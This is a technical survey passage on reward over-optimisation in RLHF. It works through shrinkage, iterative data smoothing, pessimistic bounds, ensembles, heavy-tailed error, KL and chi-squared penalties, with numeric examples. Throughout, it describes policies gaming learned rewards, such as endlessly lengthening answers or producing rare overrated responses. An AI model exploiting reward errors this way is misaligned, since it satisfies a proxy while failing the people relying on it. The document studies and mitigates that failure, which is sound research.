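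The fraction has the same form as the filter factor in Tikhonov regularisation, and here it measures how reliable the estimate is. In the example below, the prior variance is 0.25. Option A has a precise estimate, option B has a higher but noisier one, and nobody has evaluated option C.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 1.0 | 1.5 | none |
| Noise variance | 0.01 | 1 | infinite |
| Reliability | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0 |
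| Posterior mean, prior mean 0 | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Posterior standard deviation | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Posterior mean, prior mean −2 | 0.88 | −1.30 | −2 |

With a prior mean of 0, shrinkage changes the choice from B to A, and B has only about a 7 per cent chance of being better. The choice changes because the estimates differ in reliability, since shrinking them all equally would not change their order.

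Now suppose unfamiliar options such as B and C are really worth −2 on average. This is plausible for language models, because raters mostly compare fluent answers from a trained model, and most other strings of text are worse. Shrinking to 0 then overrates C by 2 and B by 1.6 on average. On a hard prompt where the best familiar response has a posterior mean of −0.5, a policy that maximises these estimates would choose C and get −2 on average. The prior matters most for the options with the least evidence, and an optimiser can choose from a vast number of such options.

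### Whether a prior solves Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Some AI safety writers argue that statisticians solved this problem decades ago, because someone who chooses the option with the highest posterior mean gets, on average, the value they estimated. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online essay, calls the solution "rather straightforward".

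The argument holds if the prior is correct. *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* rejects the general claim, and its author withdraws an earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning at least defeats regressional Goodhart, in which selection favours lucky errors. A researcher who works on a Bayesian approach agrees in a comment there that the approach needs realisability, meaning that the prior must include the true reward among its possibilities. *AISC team report* adds that an ideal belief distribution would avoid Goodhart's law as far as the agent's knowledge allows, but that the prior is difficult to specify and computationally hard to update.

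Hierarchical models ease the difficulty by estimating the prior from the options themselves. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistics blog post, notes that Smith and Winkler used this approach. In an example from a comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, one box certainly holds 50 coins. Nine others have estimates of 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54, and the error in each is the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. The nine estimates average 48.6, and their spread is barely larger than the dice alone would produce. A hierarchical model therefore shrinks the 60 to about 49, making the certain box the better choice. This is correct, since the other nine boxes held 45 coins each.

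This method needs estimates from the group whose average is in doubt, and a group of responses that nobody has compared provides none. Recent improvements to shrinkage do not solve this problem. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd and colleagues, 2026) reports less bias than earlier methods in simulations and in data from Meta, even when its modelling assumptions were badly wrong, but the winner's curse concerns options that someone has already measured.

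### One vote in a thousand

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) shows how uneven data can mislead a reward model even when the labels contain no flips. In its example, options 1, 2 and 3 have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Raters compare options 1 and 2 a thousand times, but options 1 and 3 only once. Under the Bradley–Terry model, there is a 27 per cent chance that this single comparison favours option 3. If it does, minimising the log loss puts option 3 infinitely far above option 1, and a strongly optimised policy always picks option 3 and earns 0 instead of 1.

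Their theorem shows that collecting more data need not help. Suppose there are n comparisons, for any n above 500, and each compares option 1 with option 3 with probability 1/n, and with option 2 otherwise. The chance that exactly one comparison includes option 3 is (1 − 1/n)^(n−1), which is at least 36 per cent, and the chance that the worse option wins that comparison is at least 26 per cent. There is therefore at least a 9 per cent chance that the fitted reward has an unbounded loss on new comparisons and the policy picks an option that is worse by 1. In about another 37 per cent of cases, no comparison includes option 3, so the votes leave its reward undetermined.

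Zhu and colleagues also use this setting to explain why training for only one pass works fairly well. After one gradient step from equal rewards, each option's reward is proportional to its wins minus its losses. In the example, option 1 has about 460 more wins than losses, and option 3 has at most one more. But this rule favours options that raters saw often, so an option with 510 wins and 490 losses outranks one with ten wins and no losses. An unseen option scores 0, which puts it above every option with more losses than wins.

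### Iterative data smoothing

Their own method changes the labels as well as the reward model:

1. Start with the recorded labels, y = 1 if the first response won and y = 0 if it lost.
2. Train the reward model on the current labels, with learning rate a.
3. Replace each label with (1 − b) · y + b · σ(m), where m is the new margin of the first response over the second and b sets how fast labels change.
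4. Repeat from step 2.

If raters have compared a pair many times, its margin changes quickly in training, so the reward approaches the right value while the labels are still close to the originals. The label of a pair compared only once moves towards the model's own prediction before the margin has changed much.

For simple reward models, the method turns out to be Tikhonov regularisation. Each comparison pushes the reward in proportion to a · (y − σ(m)), and the update then lowers its label by b · (y − σ(m)). The label therefore falls in fixed proportion to the push it has already given. For a single vote, training stops when

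1 − σ(m) = (b/a) · m

With b/a = 0.1, this is the equation that a quadratic penalty of 0.05 · m² gave earlier, with the same margin of about 1.6. More generally, if the reward is linear in its weights w, the weights start at zero and the steps are small, iterative data smoothing is gradient descent on

average log loss + (b/2a) · ‖w‖²

Zhu and colleagues instead prove that the method makes all rewards equal if run forever. In their proof, all the votes on a pair share one label, but in the algorithm as printed, each comparison has its own label. With separate labels, any reward stops changing once the labels match its predictions, and training that starts from zero ends at the penalised solution.

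In the three-option problem, this amount of shrinkage can correct the choice. In one example, 59 of 60 comparisons are between options 1 and 2, with a = 0.01 and b = 0.001. Even if option 3 wins the remaining comparison, the final rewards are 0.34 for option 1 and 0.09 for option 3. But an option that nobody has compared keeps its starting reward of 0, so the method shrinks to a default and would overrate such options if their true average were −2.

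### Tests of iterative data smoothing

Zhu and colleagues first tested the method on versions of this problem with 10 and 20 options and 60 comparisons. It reached the best reward as the KL limit loosened, while the ordinary loss led to over-optimisation. They used only one random seed, and the result depends heavily on which votes occur.

They then trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on prompts and responses from HH-RLHF. They sampled the labels from Bradley–Terry probabilities given by a 6-billion-parameter gold model. With the ordinary loss, the reward models began to overfit after one or two passes through the data. With smoothed labels, the test loss kept falling until training converged.

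For each method, they took the reward model with the lowest validation loss and trained a 125-million-parameter policy against it with PPO. The gold reward fell after a few thousand steps with the ordinary loss, but kept growing with smoothed labels. On a second dataset, of summaries, the two kinds of reward model had similar loss and accuracy, but the policies trained against them differed clearly in gold reward. This is direct evidence that the method affects optimisation as well as accuracy, at least for small models.

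The tests did not include a comparison with a quadratic penalty, which would show whether the changing labels add anything to plain shrinkage. The experiments on large models used b = 0.7, which is too large a step for the equivalence above to hold closely. At that setting, a label of 1 that the model considered 60 per cent likely would drop to 0.72 after one pass.

### Lower confidence bounds

Pessimism scores each response by a low plausible value of its reward. Zhu, Jiao and Jordan had proposed such a score in 2023 for rewards that are linear in known features. If φ lists a response's features and X holds the feature differences in the compared pairs, the pessimistic score is

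ŵ·φ − c · √(φᵀ(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹φ)

The square root is larger when the comparisons give less information about responses like this one, and the constant c sets how cautious the estimate is. The matrix XᵀX is the covariance of the feature differences, up to scale, and λI plays the same role as in ridge regression.

In the earlier example with detail and length, the square root at λ = 10 is 0.10 for 1 unit of detail alone and 0.30 for 1 unit of length alone. The unlucky dataset wrongly gave length a penalised weight of +0.045, so a policy without a KL penalty would lengthen its answers without limit. With the pessimistic score at c = 1, adding length to an answer with 3 units of detail raises the score only for the first 0.14 units. Beyond that, the uncertainty grows faster than the apparent benefit.

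Under the pessimistic score, length rises without limit only if the penalised weight exceeds 0.30, which happens in fewer than one dataset in 10,000. With the ridge penalty alone, length rises without limit in 31 per cent of datasets. Both methods use the same matrix, but the ridge penalty changes only the weights and leaves the score linear, whereas the pessimistic score also falls as a response moves away from the data.

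The theoretical guarantee is correspondingly stronger. Zhu and colleagues report that the loss from following the pessimistic score tends to zero if rewards are bounded and raters compare the best option often enough, even if they don't compare all the bad ones. The bound is essential because subtracting a finite amount from an infinite reward does not change the choice. The method failed in the experiment with 10 and 20 options, where rewards had no bound.

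Pessimism also makes an assumption about unseen responses. In the earlier table, C has a posterior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. With c = 1 its score is −0.5, which is still too high if such responses are worth −2 on average. With c = 4 its score is −2. Raising c therefore lowers the scores of unseen responses, as lowering the prior mean would, and the comparisons do not determine either value.

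### An adversarially chosen reward

Confidence bounds are hard to calculate for a large network. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, avoid them by letting an adversary choose the reward. The adversary tries to make the policy look bad but pays for any reward that fits the votes poorly. If L(r) is the Bradley–Terry loss, the objective is

max over π, min over r: η · {E[r(y) − r(y₀)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)} + L(r)

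Here y comes from the policy π, y₀ comes from a baseline such as the preferred responses in the dataset, and η sets the adversary's strength. In the earlier four-response example, the adversary can lower D's reward to the minimum allowed without affecting the fit, because no vote involves D. Lowering A's reward relative to B's would contradict the votes. Training a policy on this objective therefore tends to steer it away from D.

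The objective reduces to a simple loss. Under certain conditions, which linear rewards satisfy, the maximum and minimum can swap places. The best policy for a given reward then has the closed form from the first section, and its value is β · log Z. The same formula gives r(y₀) = β · log(π(y₀)/π₀(y₀)) + β · log Z, so log Z cancels and the policy minimises

DPO loss − η · β · E[log π(y₀)]

The second term is the ordinary supervised loss for imitating the baseline responses. Liu and colleagues call the method regularised preference optimisation (RPO). GRM, the method with a text loss on shared hidden states, began with a similar objective but used a separate output layer for the text loss. In RPO, the same policy supplies both the implied reward and the text probabilities, so making preferred responses more likely makes other responses, including D, less likely.

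Liu and colleagues illustrate this with three responses, a, b and c, with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and a single vote for a over b. DPO lowers the probability of b to zero, but its loss does not determine how the policy divides the rest between a and c, so the policy can produce c half the time. Adding the imitation term moves all the probability to a.

### How far the adversarial guarantee reaches

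Liu and colleagues prove that RPO's policy does nearly as well as any competing policy that the comparisons cover. With N comparisons, the gap between the two policies shrinks like 1/√N and grows with the square of a coverage coefficient. This coefficient compares how wrong a reward can be on the competing policy's responses with how wrong it is on the compared pairs. The proof assumes that the true reward is one of the rewards the adversary can choose.

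The constants make the guarantee weak in practice. If rewards range from 0 to R, the bound contains the factor (1 + e^R)², which is about 22,000 for R = 5. Even if the coverage coefficient and the reward model's complexity term both equal 1, the bound falls below the trivial limit of 5 only after about 30 million comparisons.

The experiments trained two chat models with about 7 billion parameters. With GPT-4 as the judge, RPO beat DPO on 56 per cent of 150 test prompts for one model and 54 per cent for the other, leads small enough to be due to chance. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the length-controlled win rate rose from 21.2 to 23.3 per cent for the first model, but only from 15.4 to 15.5 per cent for the second.

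As further evidence against over-optimisation, Liu and colleagues report that the probability of the preferred responses fell much less during training with RPO than with DPO. But RPO's extra term rewards that probability, so the measure is not independent of the method. A plot of gold reward against KL divergence would be a better test.

### Uncertainty from the last layer

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, keep a separate reward model and estimate its uncertainty from its hidden states. Let e be the hidden state from which the final layer calculates a response's score. The uncertainty is proportional to

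√(eᵀM⁻¹e), with M = λI + the sum of eeᵀ over all responses in the comparisons

This is the earlier confidence bound with hidden states as features, except that the matrix M is summed over individual responses rather than the differences between the two responses in each pair. Suppose both responses in each of 100 pairs have about 1 unit of length and differ by only 0.1. With λ = 10, the uncertainty for 6 units of length is 1.81 when calculated from differences, but 0.41 when calculated from M. M therefore gives low uncertainty about length even though the comparisons provide little information about its effect.

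Their policy method, AdvPO, applies pessimism to the policy as a whole. It maximises the policy's expected reward under the worst-case final-layer weights in the confidence region, using the same weights for every response. If g is the policy's average hidden state minus the average for a set of reference responses, this lowers the expected reward by a multiple of √(gᵀM⁻¹g). Suppose half of a policy's answers are 2 units longer than the reference answers and half are 2 units shorter. A penalty on each response would penalise both halves. AdvPO applies no penalty for length, because an error in the length weight would overrate one half by as much as it underrated the other.

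To test over-optimisation, Zhang and colleagues used a 13-billion-parameter gold model with 7-billion-parameter proxies and policies. With PPO, the gold reward eventually fell while the proxy reward rose, and the estimated uncertainty generally rose as the two diverged. AdvPO kept the gold reward high, but it also kept the KL divergence small, so stopping PPO early may provide some of the same benefit.

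They then trained reward models on human preferences and had GPT-4 and human annotators compare the finished policies. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that AdvPO won and lost on dialogues from HH-RLHF and on summaries of Reddit posts. The rest were ties.

| Opponent | Dialogue: wins / losses | Summaries: wins / losses |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31.0 / 20.0 | 75 / 18 |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5 / 25.0 | 55 / 39 |
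| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5 / 30.5 | 74 / 17 |
| Same uncertainty, penalty on each response | 36.0 / 24.5 | 67 / 30 |
| Ensemble of three 3B reward models | 43.0 / 30.5 | 77 / 20 |
| Ensemble of three 7B reward models | 29.3 / 21.9 | 60 / 33 |

Good reference responses seem to explain much of AdvPO's lead over PPO on summaries. The lead drops from 57 points to 16 when PPO also uses these responses, and AdvPO without them loses to the full method by 57 points. The 16-point lead is the better estimate of what pessimism adds.

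### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble estimates uncertainty from how much its reward models disagree. A developer trains several models on the same comparisons with different random seeds, and scores each response by its average reward minus γ times the variance. Suppose three models give a familiar response rewards of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and give an unfamiliar response −1, 3 and 4. The unfamiliar response has the higher average (2 versus 1), but with γ = 0.5 it scores −0.3 and the familiar response scores 1.0.

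*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested this score and a stricter one, the lowest score from any ensemble member. It extended Gao and colleagues' design by flipping 25 per cent of the labels in some runs. With and without flips, both scores almost eliminated over-optimisation under best-of-n and improved performance by up to 70 per cent. Under PPO, both scores reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it without lowering performance. Flipped labels affect an ensemble less when its members fit different errors, because their disagreement lowers the score.

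The method fails when the members make the same mistake. If the three models had given the unfamiliar response 3.9, 4.0 and 4.1, its score would be almost 4, whatever its true quality. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that ensembles did better than single models, and better still when their members differed from pretraining onwards rather than only in fine-tuning. But policies still exploited errors that every member shared.

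Ensembles also take more compute to train and run. AdvPO, using a single 7B model, beat ensembles of three 7B models, but it also applied the penalty differently and added reference responses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing the source of the uncertainty. The choice of ensemble matters too. In Zhang and colleagues' synthetic test on summaries, disagreement among three 3B models was negatively correlated with the gap between proxy and gold rewards, so it was not useful as a warning.

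### Errors that look certain

Every method in this section that estimates uncertainty can miss an error in the form of the reward. Suppose the earlier raters, who compare answers of 50 to 200 words, cast 5,000 votes on pairs that differ by 60 words. A linear reward fitted to these votes rises by 0.02 per word. A 5,000-word answer then scores 100, with a standard error of only about 3, because so many votes determine the slope. Subtracting five standard errors still leaves a score of about 85. The models in an ensemble would also agree closely, since each would estimate nearly the same slope.

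The calculation is correct only if the reward stays linear beyond 200 words. A model that allowed the reward to level off or fall would give far less certain predictions there. This is the realisability problem again, because a prior that includes only straight lines gives the true reward zero probability.

Shared rater errors cause a similar failure, because more votes reduce the uncertainty about a reward that is already wrong. Zhu and colleagues attribute over-optimisation mainly to random variation in the votes, but acknowledge that bias may also contribute.

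### The price of caution

A pessimistic score marks down unfamiliar responses whether they are good or bad, so the caution that prevents harmful lengthening can also prevent most of the useful shortening. In the example with detail and length, raters prefer shorter answers, and cutting 2 units of length would raise the gold reward by 1. Suppose the penalised weight on length is −0.045, which has the correct sign. At c = 1, the pessimistic score favours cutting only 0.14 units from an answer with 3 units of detail, which raises the gold reward by 0.07.

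Zhang and colleagues make the same point about penalties on individual responses, which can prevent a policy from finding the right direction at all. They use reference responses and a single adversary to try to reduce this problem. Regret-based rules, which count a missed opportunity as a loss, allow more risk for the same reason.

New comparisons can reduce both the uncertainty and the loss from assuming the worst. When collecting data, a developer can reverse the rule and show raters the responses whose rewards are high but uncertain. Zhang and colleagues suggest using their uncertainty estimates to select data this way but did not test it.

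With more caution, a good response needs more evidence before the policy can use it. In the example of options A and C, with the prior mean of 0, suppose that C is really worth 2. Raters now report its value directly, with a noise variance of 1 per report, and their reports average 2. At c = 1, C's pessimistic score overtakes A's after six reports. At c = 4, the value that gave unseen responses the right average of −2, it takes fourteen reports.

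## Whether a better-fitted reward can be maximised safely

The hope behind regularised reward learning rests on an argument with three steps:

1. Regularisation lowers the reward model's average error on responses like those that raters compared.
2. A lower average error there means a lower error on the responses that the optimised policy produces.
3. If the error on those responses is low, the policy loses little gold reward.

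Regularisation usually lowers the average error. A suitable ridge penalty reduced it in the example with detail and length, and GRM's text loss raised accuracy on unseen pairs. But regularisation doesn't correct an error that most raters share, because a better fit to their labels reproduces it.

The move from a small error to a small loss is nearly sound. Let J(π) be a policy's expected gold reward and Ĵ(π) its expected learned reward. If π̂ maximises Ĵ and π* maximises J, then Ĵ(π̂) is at least Ĵ(π*), so

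J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)]

The loss is therefore small if the learned reward is accurate for both policies. Accuracy on the trained policy's responses alone is not enough, because a reward model that scores mediocre answers correctly but underrates excellent ones leads to a mediocre policy. The weakest step is the middle one, from the responses in the raters' comparisons to those the policy produces.

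### Error-regret mismatch

In a 2025 post on the online forum LessWrong, Lukas Fluri summarises a paper he wrote with five colleagues about how this step fails. They call it an error-regret mismatch when a reward model has a small average error on its training distribution but its optimal policy has a large regret. They divide the error by the range of the true reward, and scale regret from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. They call a data distribution safe, for an error level ε and a regret L, if every learned reward with an average error of at most ε leads to a policy with regret below L.

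If every response has some chance of appearing in the data, a small enough ε makes the distribution safe. With one prompt and one step, their sufficient condition reduces to

ε < L · p / √2

where p is the probability of the rarest response. To make a policy prefer a response with regret L to the best response, the learned reward must misjudge the two by at least L in total. But an error on a response with probability p adds only p times its size to the average.

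In the earlier example with 1,000 equally likely responses, 999 had a gold reward of 0 and one had −5. A learned reward slightly above 0 for the bad response gives an average error of just over 0.005, or 0.1 per cent of the gold reward's range. A policy that maximises this reward without a KL penalty always produces the bad response, so its regret is 1. An average error below 0.1 per cent rules this out. If the bad response made up only a millionth of the data, the limit would be a thousand times lower, and a test set of 10,000 pairs would have a 2 per cent chance of containing the response.

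Suppose the developer fixes ε in advance. Fluri and colleagues prove that the data are unsafe whenever some policy has a regret of at least L and its responses have a combined probability below ε in the data. They construct a learned reward that gives those responses the maximum value of the true reward and matches the true reward on all others. Its average error is below ε, but the bad policy is optimal under it.

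Collecting different data may not help. If ε is 1 per cent and there are more than 100 bad policies that share no responses, the responses of at least one policy must have a combined probability below 1 per cent in any dataset. The post's example is a chatbot that could phrase a harmful answer in many styles, including one with a cat emoji in place of every space.

### The same mismatch under a KL penalty

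Fluri and colleagues extend both results to policies trained with a penalty for departing from the reference policy. If the data cover everything and the reference policy is not already optimal for the penalised true reward, a small enough error in the learned reward guarantees that the trained policy has lower regret than the reference policy. But RLHF with a KL penalty is unsafe at a fixed error if, for every prompt, the reference policy assigns a low enough probability to some bad response.

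Suppose ordinary responses have gold and learned rewards of 0, and a bad response has a gold reward of −5 and probability p under the reference policy. At β = 1, the bad response makes up half of the optimal policy's output if its learned reward is log((1 − p)/p).

| Probability of the bad response | Learned reward at which it fills half the output | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.6 | 0.096 |
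| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.012 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 0.00002 |

The overestimate needed grows only logarithmically as the bad response becomes rarer, while the response's weight in the average falls in proportion to p. In the last row, misordering every pair that includes the bad response lowers accuracy on held-out pairs by only 0.0002 percentage points.

These worst-case results show that a harmful reward model with a small error exists, but they do not estimate how likely training is to produce one. The post acknowledges that deep learning often does better than its worst case and describes the results as weak evidence that current methods are not ready for high-stakes use.

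That gap means regularisation can help, because a penalty affects which low-error reward training selects. A squared penalty discourages an isolated reward of 13.8 that no label supports, but it does much less to discourage a reward that rises smoothly with length.

### Light and heavy tails

Whether a KL penalty can contain overestimates of reward depends on how large they become on rare responses. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as V + X, where V is true quality and X is error. The error is heavy-tailed if, as t grows, the probability that it exceeds t falls more slowly than e^(−kt) for every k > 0. Power laws are heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

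With heavy-tailed error, a policy can reach any average proxy reward at almost no KL cost. Their proof picks a high threshold t and a constant c, then makes responses above the threshold appear with probability c/t. This raises the average proxy reward by roughly c or more. If q is the original chance of exceeding t, the KL divergence is at most about

(c/t) · log(1/q)

For a heavy tail, log(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so the cost tends to zero as the threshold rises.

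Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³. A policy that produces responses with errors above 1,000 in 1 per cent of cases, and otherwise copies the reference policy, gains at least 10 points of proxy reward with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the reference. A policy that produces errors above 100,000 in 0.01 per cent of cases makes a similar gain with a divergence of 0.002 nats. Under both policies, nearly all the responses are neither better nor worse than before. If the chance were e^(−t) instead, each policy would have a divergence of about 10 nats.

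For light-tailed error, the Donsker–Varadhan formula, a standard result in probability, limits the average error under any policy π. For every positive k,

E_π[X] ≤ (KL + log E₀[e^(kX)]) / k

where E₀ is the average under the reference policy. A light tail makes the right side finite for some k, so a limit on KL also limits the error. For a heavy tail it is infinite for every k, and the formula gives no limit.

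If the error X is also independent of quality V, the penalised policy achieves the same average quality as if it had maximised V itself at the same β. The policy weights each response by exp((V + X)/β), which is exp(V/β) times exp(X/β), and the second factor does not affect the distribution of V. The error only adds to the KL divergence. If V and X both have a standard normal distribution, average quality rises by 1/β and the KL divergence is 1/β², half of which comes from the error. Kwa and colleagues prove that quality then grows without limit as β falls to zero, provided that V has no upper limit.

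They reach similar conclusions for a rule that accepts any response whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, which is close to what best-of-n does. As the threshold rises, heavy-tailed error brings the average quality of accepted responses back to the reference policy's average. If the error is independent and its tail is light enough, the average quality can instead rise without limit.

The heavy-tail theorem shows that there are policies with high reward, almost no KL divergence and no gain in true utility, but not that training would produce them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the KL divergence would both grow during training.

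### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues then tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling 7B-alpha, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The smaller model's rewards on random strings and Starling's on the Llama texts were roughly normally distributed, which suggests light tails. Starling's rewards on random strings did not show clearly whether the tails were light.

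Random samples rarely include extreme rewards, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one had a reward of 2.24, but its log-probability under the Llama model was about −1,340. Producing it 1 per cent of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence from the Llama model and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

This is encouraging evidence about two reward models, though a stronger search might find worse sequences. The test also measures the tail of the reward, so the tail of the error has to be inferred. A light-tailed reward usually means a light-tailed error, although two heavy tails can in principle cancel in the sum.

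Independent light-tailed error should not make the gold reward fall, so it does not explain Gao and colleagues' results. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the error depends on quality. In their example, quality V has a standard normal distribution. The error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise, so it averages zero at every level of quality. The highest scores still come almost entirely from middling responses with large positive errors. As the score threshold rises, average quality approaches 1 (the paper gives 0) instead of growing without limit. For quality to fall, the error must depend on it more strongly, as when a reward for length keeps rising after extra length has begun to do harm.

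### Bounding the reward

A bounded reward has no heavy tail, and Kwa and colleagues recommend one to prevent the extreme failure. Suppose the learned reward lies in an interval of width B. The optimal penalised policy can multiply a response's probability by at most e^(B/β), because Z is at least e^(r_min/β), where r_min is the lowest reward. The average error under the policy is therefore at most e^(B/β) times the average error under the reference policy.

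For B = 5 and β = 1, the factor is 148. A bad response with a probability of one in a million can then make up at most 0.015 per cent of the output. But a class of bad responses with a combined probability of 1 per cent can make up 60 per cent, if they all score at the top of the range and everything else scores at the bottom. At β = 0.25, even the one-in-a-million response can make up 99.8 per cent. A bound therefore limits the damage at a given β, but the limit soon becomes too loose to be useful as β falls.

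Without a KL penalty, a bound that preserves the order of the scores, such as a logistic function, has no effect. Clipping can help by creating ties. In the four-response example, clipping every reward at 2 reduces D's learned reward from 5 to 2, the same as A's. A policy that chooses between them at random then gets an average true reward of 1 instead of 0. But the developer has to know where to clip, because with a limit of 3, D would still have the highest learned reward.

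Bounding the reward can also remove real information. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose profits really are heavy-tailed. If the developer clips the reward, the agent has no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

### Chi-squared penalties

Another response is to leave the reward as fitted and change the penalty on the policy. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL divergence is too weak a penalty and propose the chi-squared divergence instead. They measure how far a policy relies on poorly covered responses by the coverage coefficient

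C = E_π[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

which is 1 for the reference policy. If a policy produces a one-in-a-million response half the time, its KL divergence is only 6.2 nats, but C is about 250,000.

The coefficient supplies the missing link between the data and the policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average size of the error under π is at most

√(C × mean squared error under π₀)

The chi-squared divergence is C − 1, up to a constant factor, so penalising it controls this bound directly. The bound holds even for heavy-tailed error, as long as the mean squared error is finite.

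With a penalty of (β/2)(C − 1), the optimal policy satisfies

π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) = max(0, 1 + (r(x, y) − c)/β)

where c makes the probabilities add up to one. Probability now rises linearly with the reward, where a KL penalty makes it rise exponentially. In the earlier table at β = 1, the bad response would need learned rewards of about 49, 500 and 500,000 to fill half the output. The average error would have to be at least 0.5 in every row, so a small average error would now rule out this failure.

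The protection does not cover errors on common responses. In the earlier example, where one of two equally good answers is overrated by half a point, the chi-squared policy at β = 0.1 always produces the overrated answer.

Huang and colleagues apply the idea in a direct alignment method, χPO, which changes one line of DPO. It combines the two penalties, so the implied reward is β · (w + log w) instead of DPO's β · log w, where w = π/π₀ and both rewards are defined up to a shift for each prompt. They prove that the resulting policy does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well, and is never much worse than the reference policy. For ordinary methods such as PPO and DPO, comparable guarantees depend on how well the data cover the worst-covered policy that training could consider.

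They use this result to argue that over-optimisation happens partly because algorithms make poor use of the comparisons they have. They also show that this kind of guarantee does not hold for DPO with an added imitation term, as in RPO, unless the set of possible policies is convex, which it is not for language models. Their own guarantee relies on the Bradley–Terry model, and they prove that no method can match it for general preferences, which can form cycles. The experiments compare χPO with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts, and neither method fits a separate reward model.

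### Keeping to the text that raters saw

A KL or chi-squared penalty discourages distance from the reference policy, even where the reward model is reliable. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, try to mark out the reliable region itself. As in GRM, their reward model keeps the language model's original output layer, which here learns to predict the next token in the preference data. A token counts as supported if this prediction gives it a positive probability. (A standard output layer never gives exactly zero, so an implementation needs a cut-off.)

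During reinforcement learning, a value function estimates the future reward of each token. BSPO assigns unsupported tokens the lowest possible value and applies the usual update to supported ones. Dai and colleagues prove that repeated updates lead to the best policy that uses only supported tokens, as judged by the learned reward. The policy can therefore still exploit mistakes in that reward within the supported region.

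Those mistakes are common. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9 per cent of pairs of supported responses and 58.1 per cent of pairs of unsupported ones. The test also works token by token, so every token in a response can be supported even when the whole response is unlike any that raters compared.

Dai and colleagues used a gold model with 8 billion parameters and trained proxies with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters on 30,000 pairs. The policy had 7 billion parameters. With every proxy, BSPO's gold reward kept rising and ended higher than with plain PPO, a KL penalty, a limit on the proxy reward or either of two kinds of ensemble. Policies trained with KL penalties of several strengths over-optimised at KL divergences where BSPO did not.

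This experiment is also evidence about regularised rewards, because Dai and colleagues used the same GRM-style proxies for the baselines, and most of the baselines still over-optimised. In Yang and colleagues' tests, by contrast, GRM's gold reward was still rising when training stopped. Differences in models, data or training length could explain the conflict, but a text loss evidently does not always make a reward safe to maximise.

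### Robust regret

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, look for a policy whose regret stays small under every reward close to the learned one. An adversary may change the rewards of a prompt's possible responses by a total of δ. The worst-case regret then has a closed form:

δ + max over i of (rᵢ − δ · πᵢ) − Σ πᵢ · rᵢ

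where rᵢ is the learned reward of response i and πᵢ its probability. The adversary does best by spending the whole of δ on one response with a high score and a low probability. To guard against this, the policy moves some probability to high-scoring alternatives.

In the four-response example with D's learned reward at 5, a budget of δ = 5 is just large enough to include the true rewards. The best robust policy produces D 80 per cent of the time and A 20 per cent. Its expected gold reward is 0.4, compared with 0 for always producing D. The gain is small because the budget does not distinguish between responses, even though raters compared A and never compared D. The feasible sets that Lazzati and Metelli use would allow much more doubt about D.

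The method adds a bonus to the learned reward of some sampled responses and leaves the rest of the training algorithm, GRPO, unchanged. The budget δ grows as the policy moves away from the reference policy, but the objective has no KL penalty. Wang and colleagues compared the method with others using the same 500-million-parameter policy, a proxy that agreed with the gold model on 85.7 per cent of pairs, and five random seeds. The other methods included InfoRM, an information-theoretic way of fitting the reward, and "robust value", which maximises the worst-case reward with the same budget.

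| Method | Peak gold reward | KL at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Robust regret | 1.43 | 32.5 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 38.8 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 27.2 |
| Ensemble with a penalty for disagreement | 1.00 | 36.2 |
| BSPO | 0.96 | 42.2 |
| InfoRM | 0.87 | 44.7 |
| Robust value | 0.79 | 33.3 |

In this comparison, BSPO, the ensemble and InfoRM all did worse than plain GRPO and PPO, but the BSPO and ensemble papers report the opposite. The ranking seems to depend on the models and tuning. As in some of the earlier experiments, finding each peak requires the gold reward, and the proxy and gold models share an architecture.

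Wang and colleagues prove that robust regret does at least as well as robust value if the learned reward ranks every response correctly. But under that assumption, a policy that maximised the learned reward would do at least as well as both, so the theorem adds little to our understanding of over-optimisation.

### Flat maxima

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) steer the policy away from sharp peaks in the learned reward. If true quality changes gradually between similar responses, a learned reward that jumps between them must be wrong about at least one. For example, if the true rewards of two similar responses differ by at most 0.2 but the learned rewards differ by more than 2, the paper's bound implies that the pair adds at least 0.22 to the expected Bradley–Terry loss.

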